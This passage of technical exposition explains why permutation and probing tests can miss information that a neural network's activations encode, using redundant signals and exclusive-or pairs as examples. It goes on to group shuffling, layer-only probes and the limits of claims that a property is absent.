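As with the ten copies of one signal, shuffling a single input barely changes the score. An analyst would need about 11,000 test examples for an 80% chance of detecting the rise of 0.00002. If the score were accuracy, the change could be exactly zero on any realistic test set.

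Retraining on one activation reveals the information in this example, but it can fail when the encoding is non-linear. Suppose that each of 100 pairs of activations encodes the same yes-or-no property as an exclusive-or, so the two values in a pair differ for yes and agree for no. The pairs are otherwise independent. Shuffling one activation breaks only one pair, and the other 99 still give the right answer. A probe trained on that activation alone performs at chance. Both tests therefore give zero for each activation, even though every pair encodes the property.

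Conditional permutation doesn't solve the problem. Li and Janson note that internal components are often exact functions of one another. If a probe receives every layer, its other inputs may completely determine the activation being permuted, in which case the conditional score is zero.

An analyst can begin testing for absence by shuffling larger groups together, such as all the activations in one layer. If the probe's loss doesn't change, the probe doesn't rely on that layer. But another layer may still supply the same information, since the running total carries it from one layer to the next.

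As with groups of ordinary features, retraining the probe without the layer shows only whether the probe can do without it. Training a probe on the layer alone tests whether the layer itself encodes the property.

If that last probe fails, the result is more convincing when stronger probes fail too. A linear probe, for example, would miss the exclusive-or pairs even if it received both halves of each pair. But stronger probes need more training examples.

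Success with a more powerful probe is also harder to interpret, because a large enough probe may compute the property itself from the words that the activations preserve. Running the same probe on word counts and on a model with random weights helps to detect this. In principle, a layer that preserves the whole text contains every property that follows from it. A claim that a property is absent therefore means that a certain kind of probe, trained on a certain amount of data, could not read the property from those activations, and the claim has to specify both.
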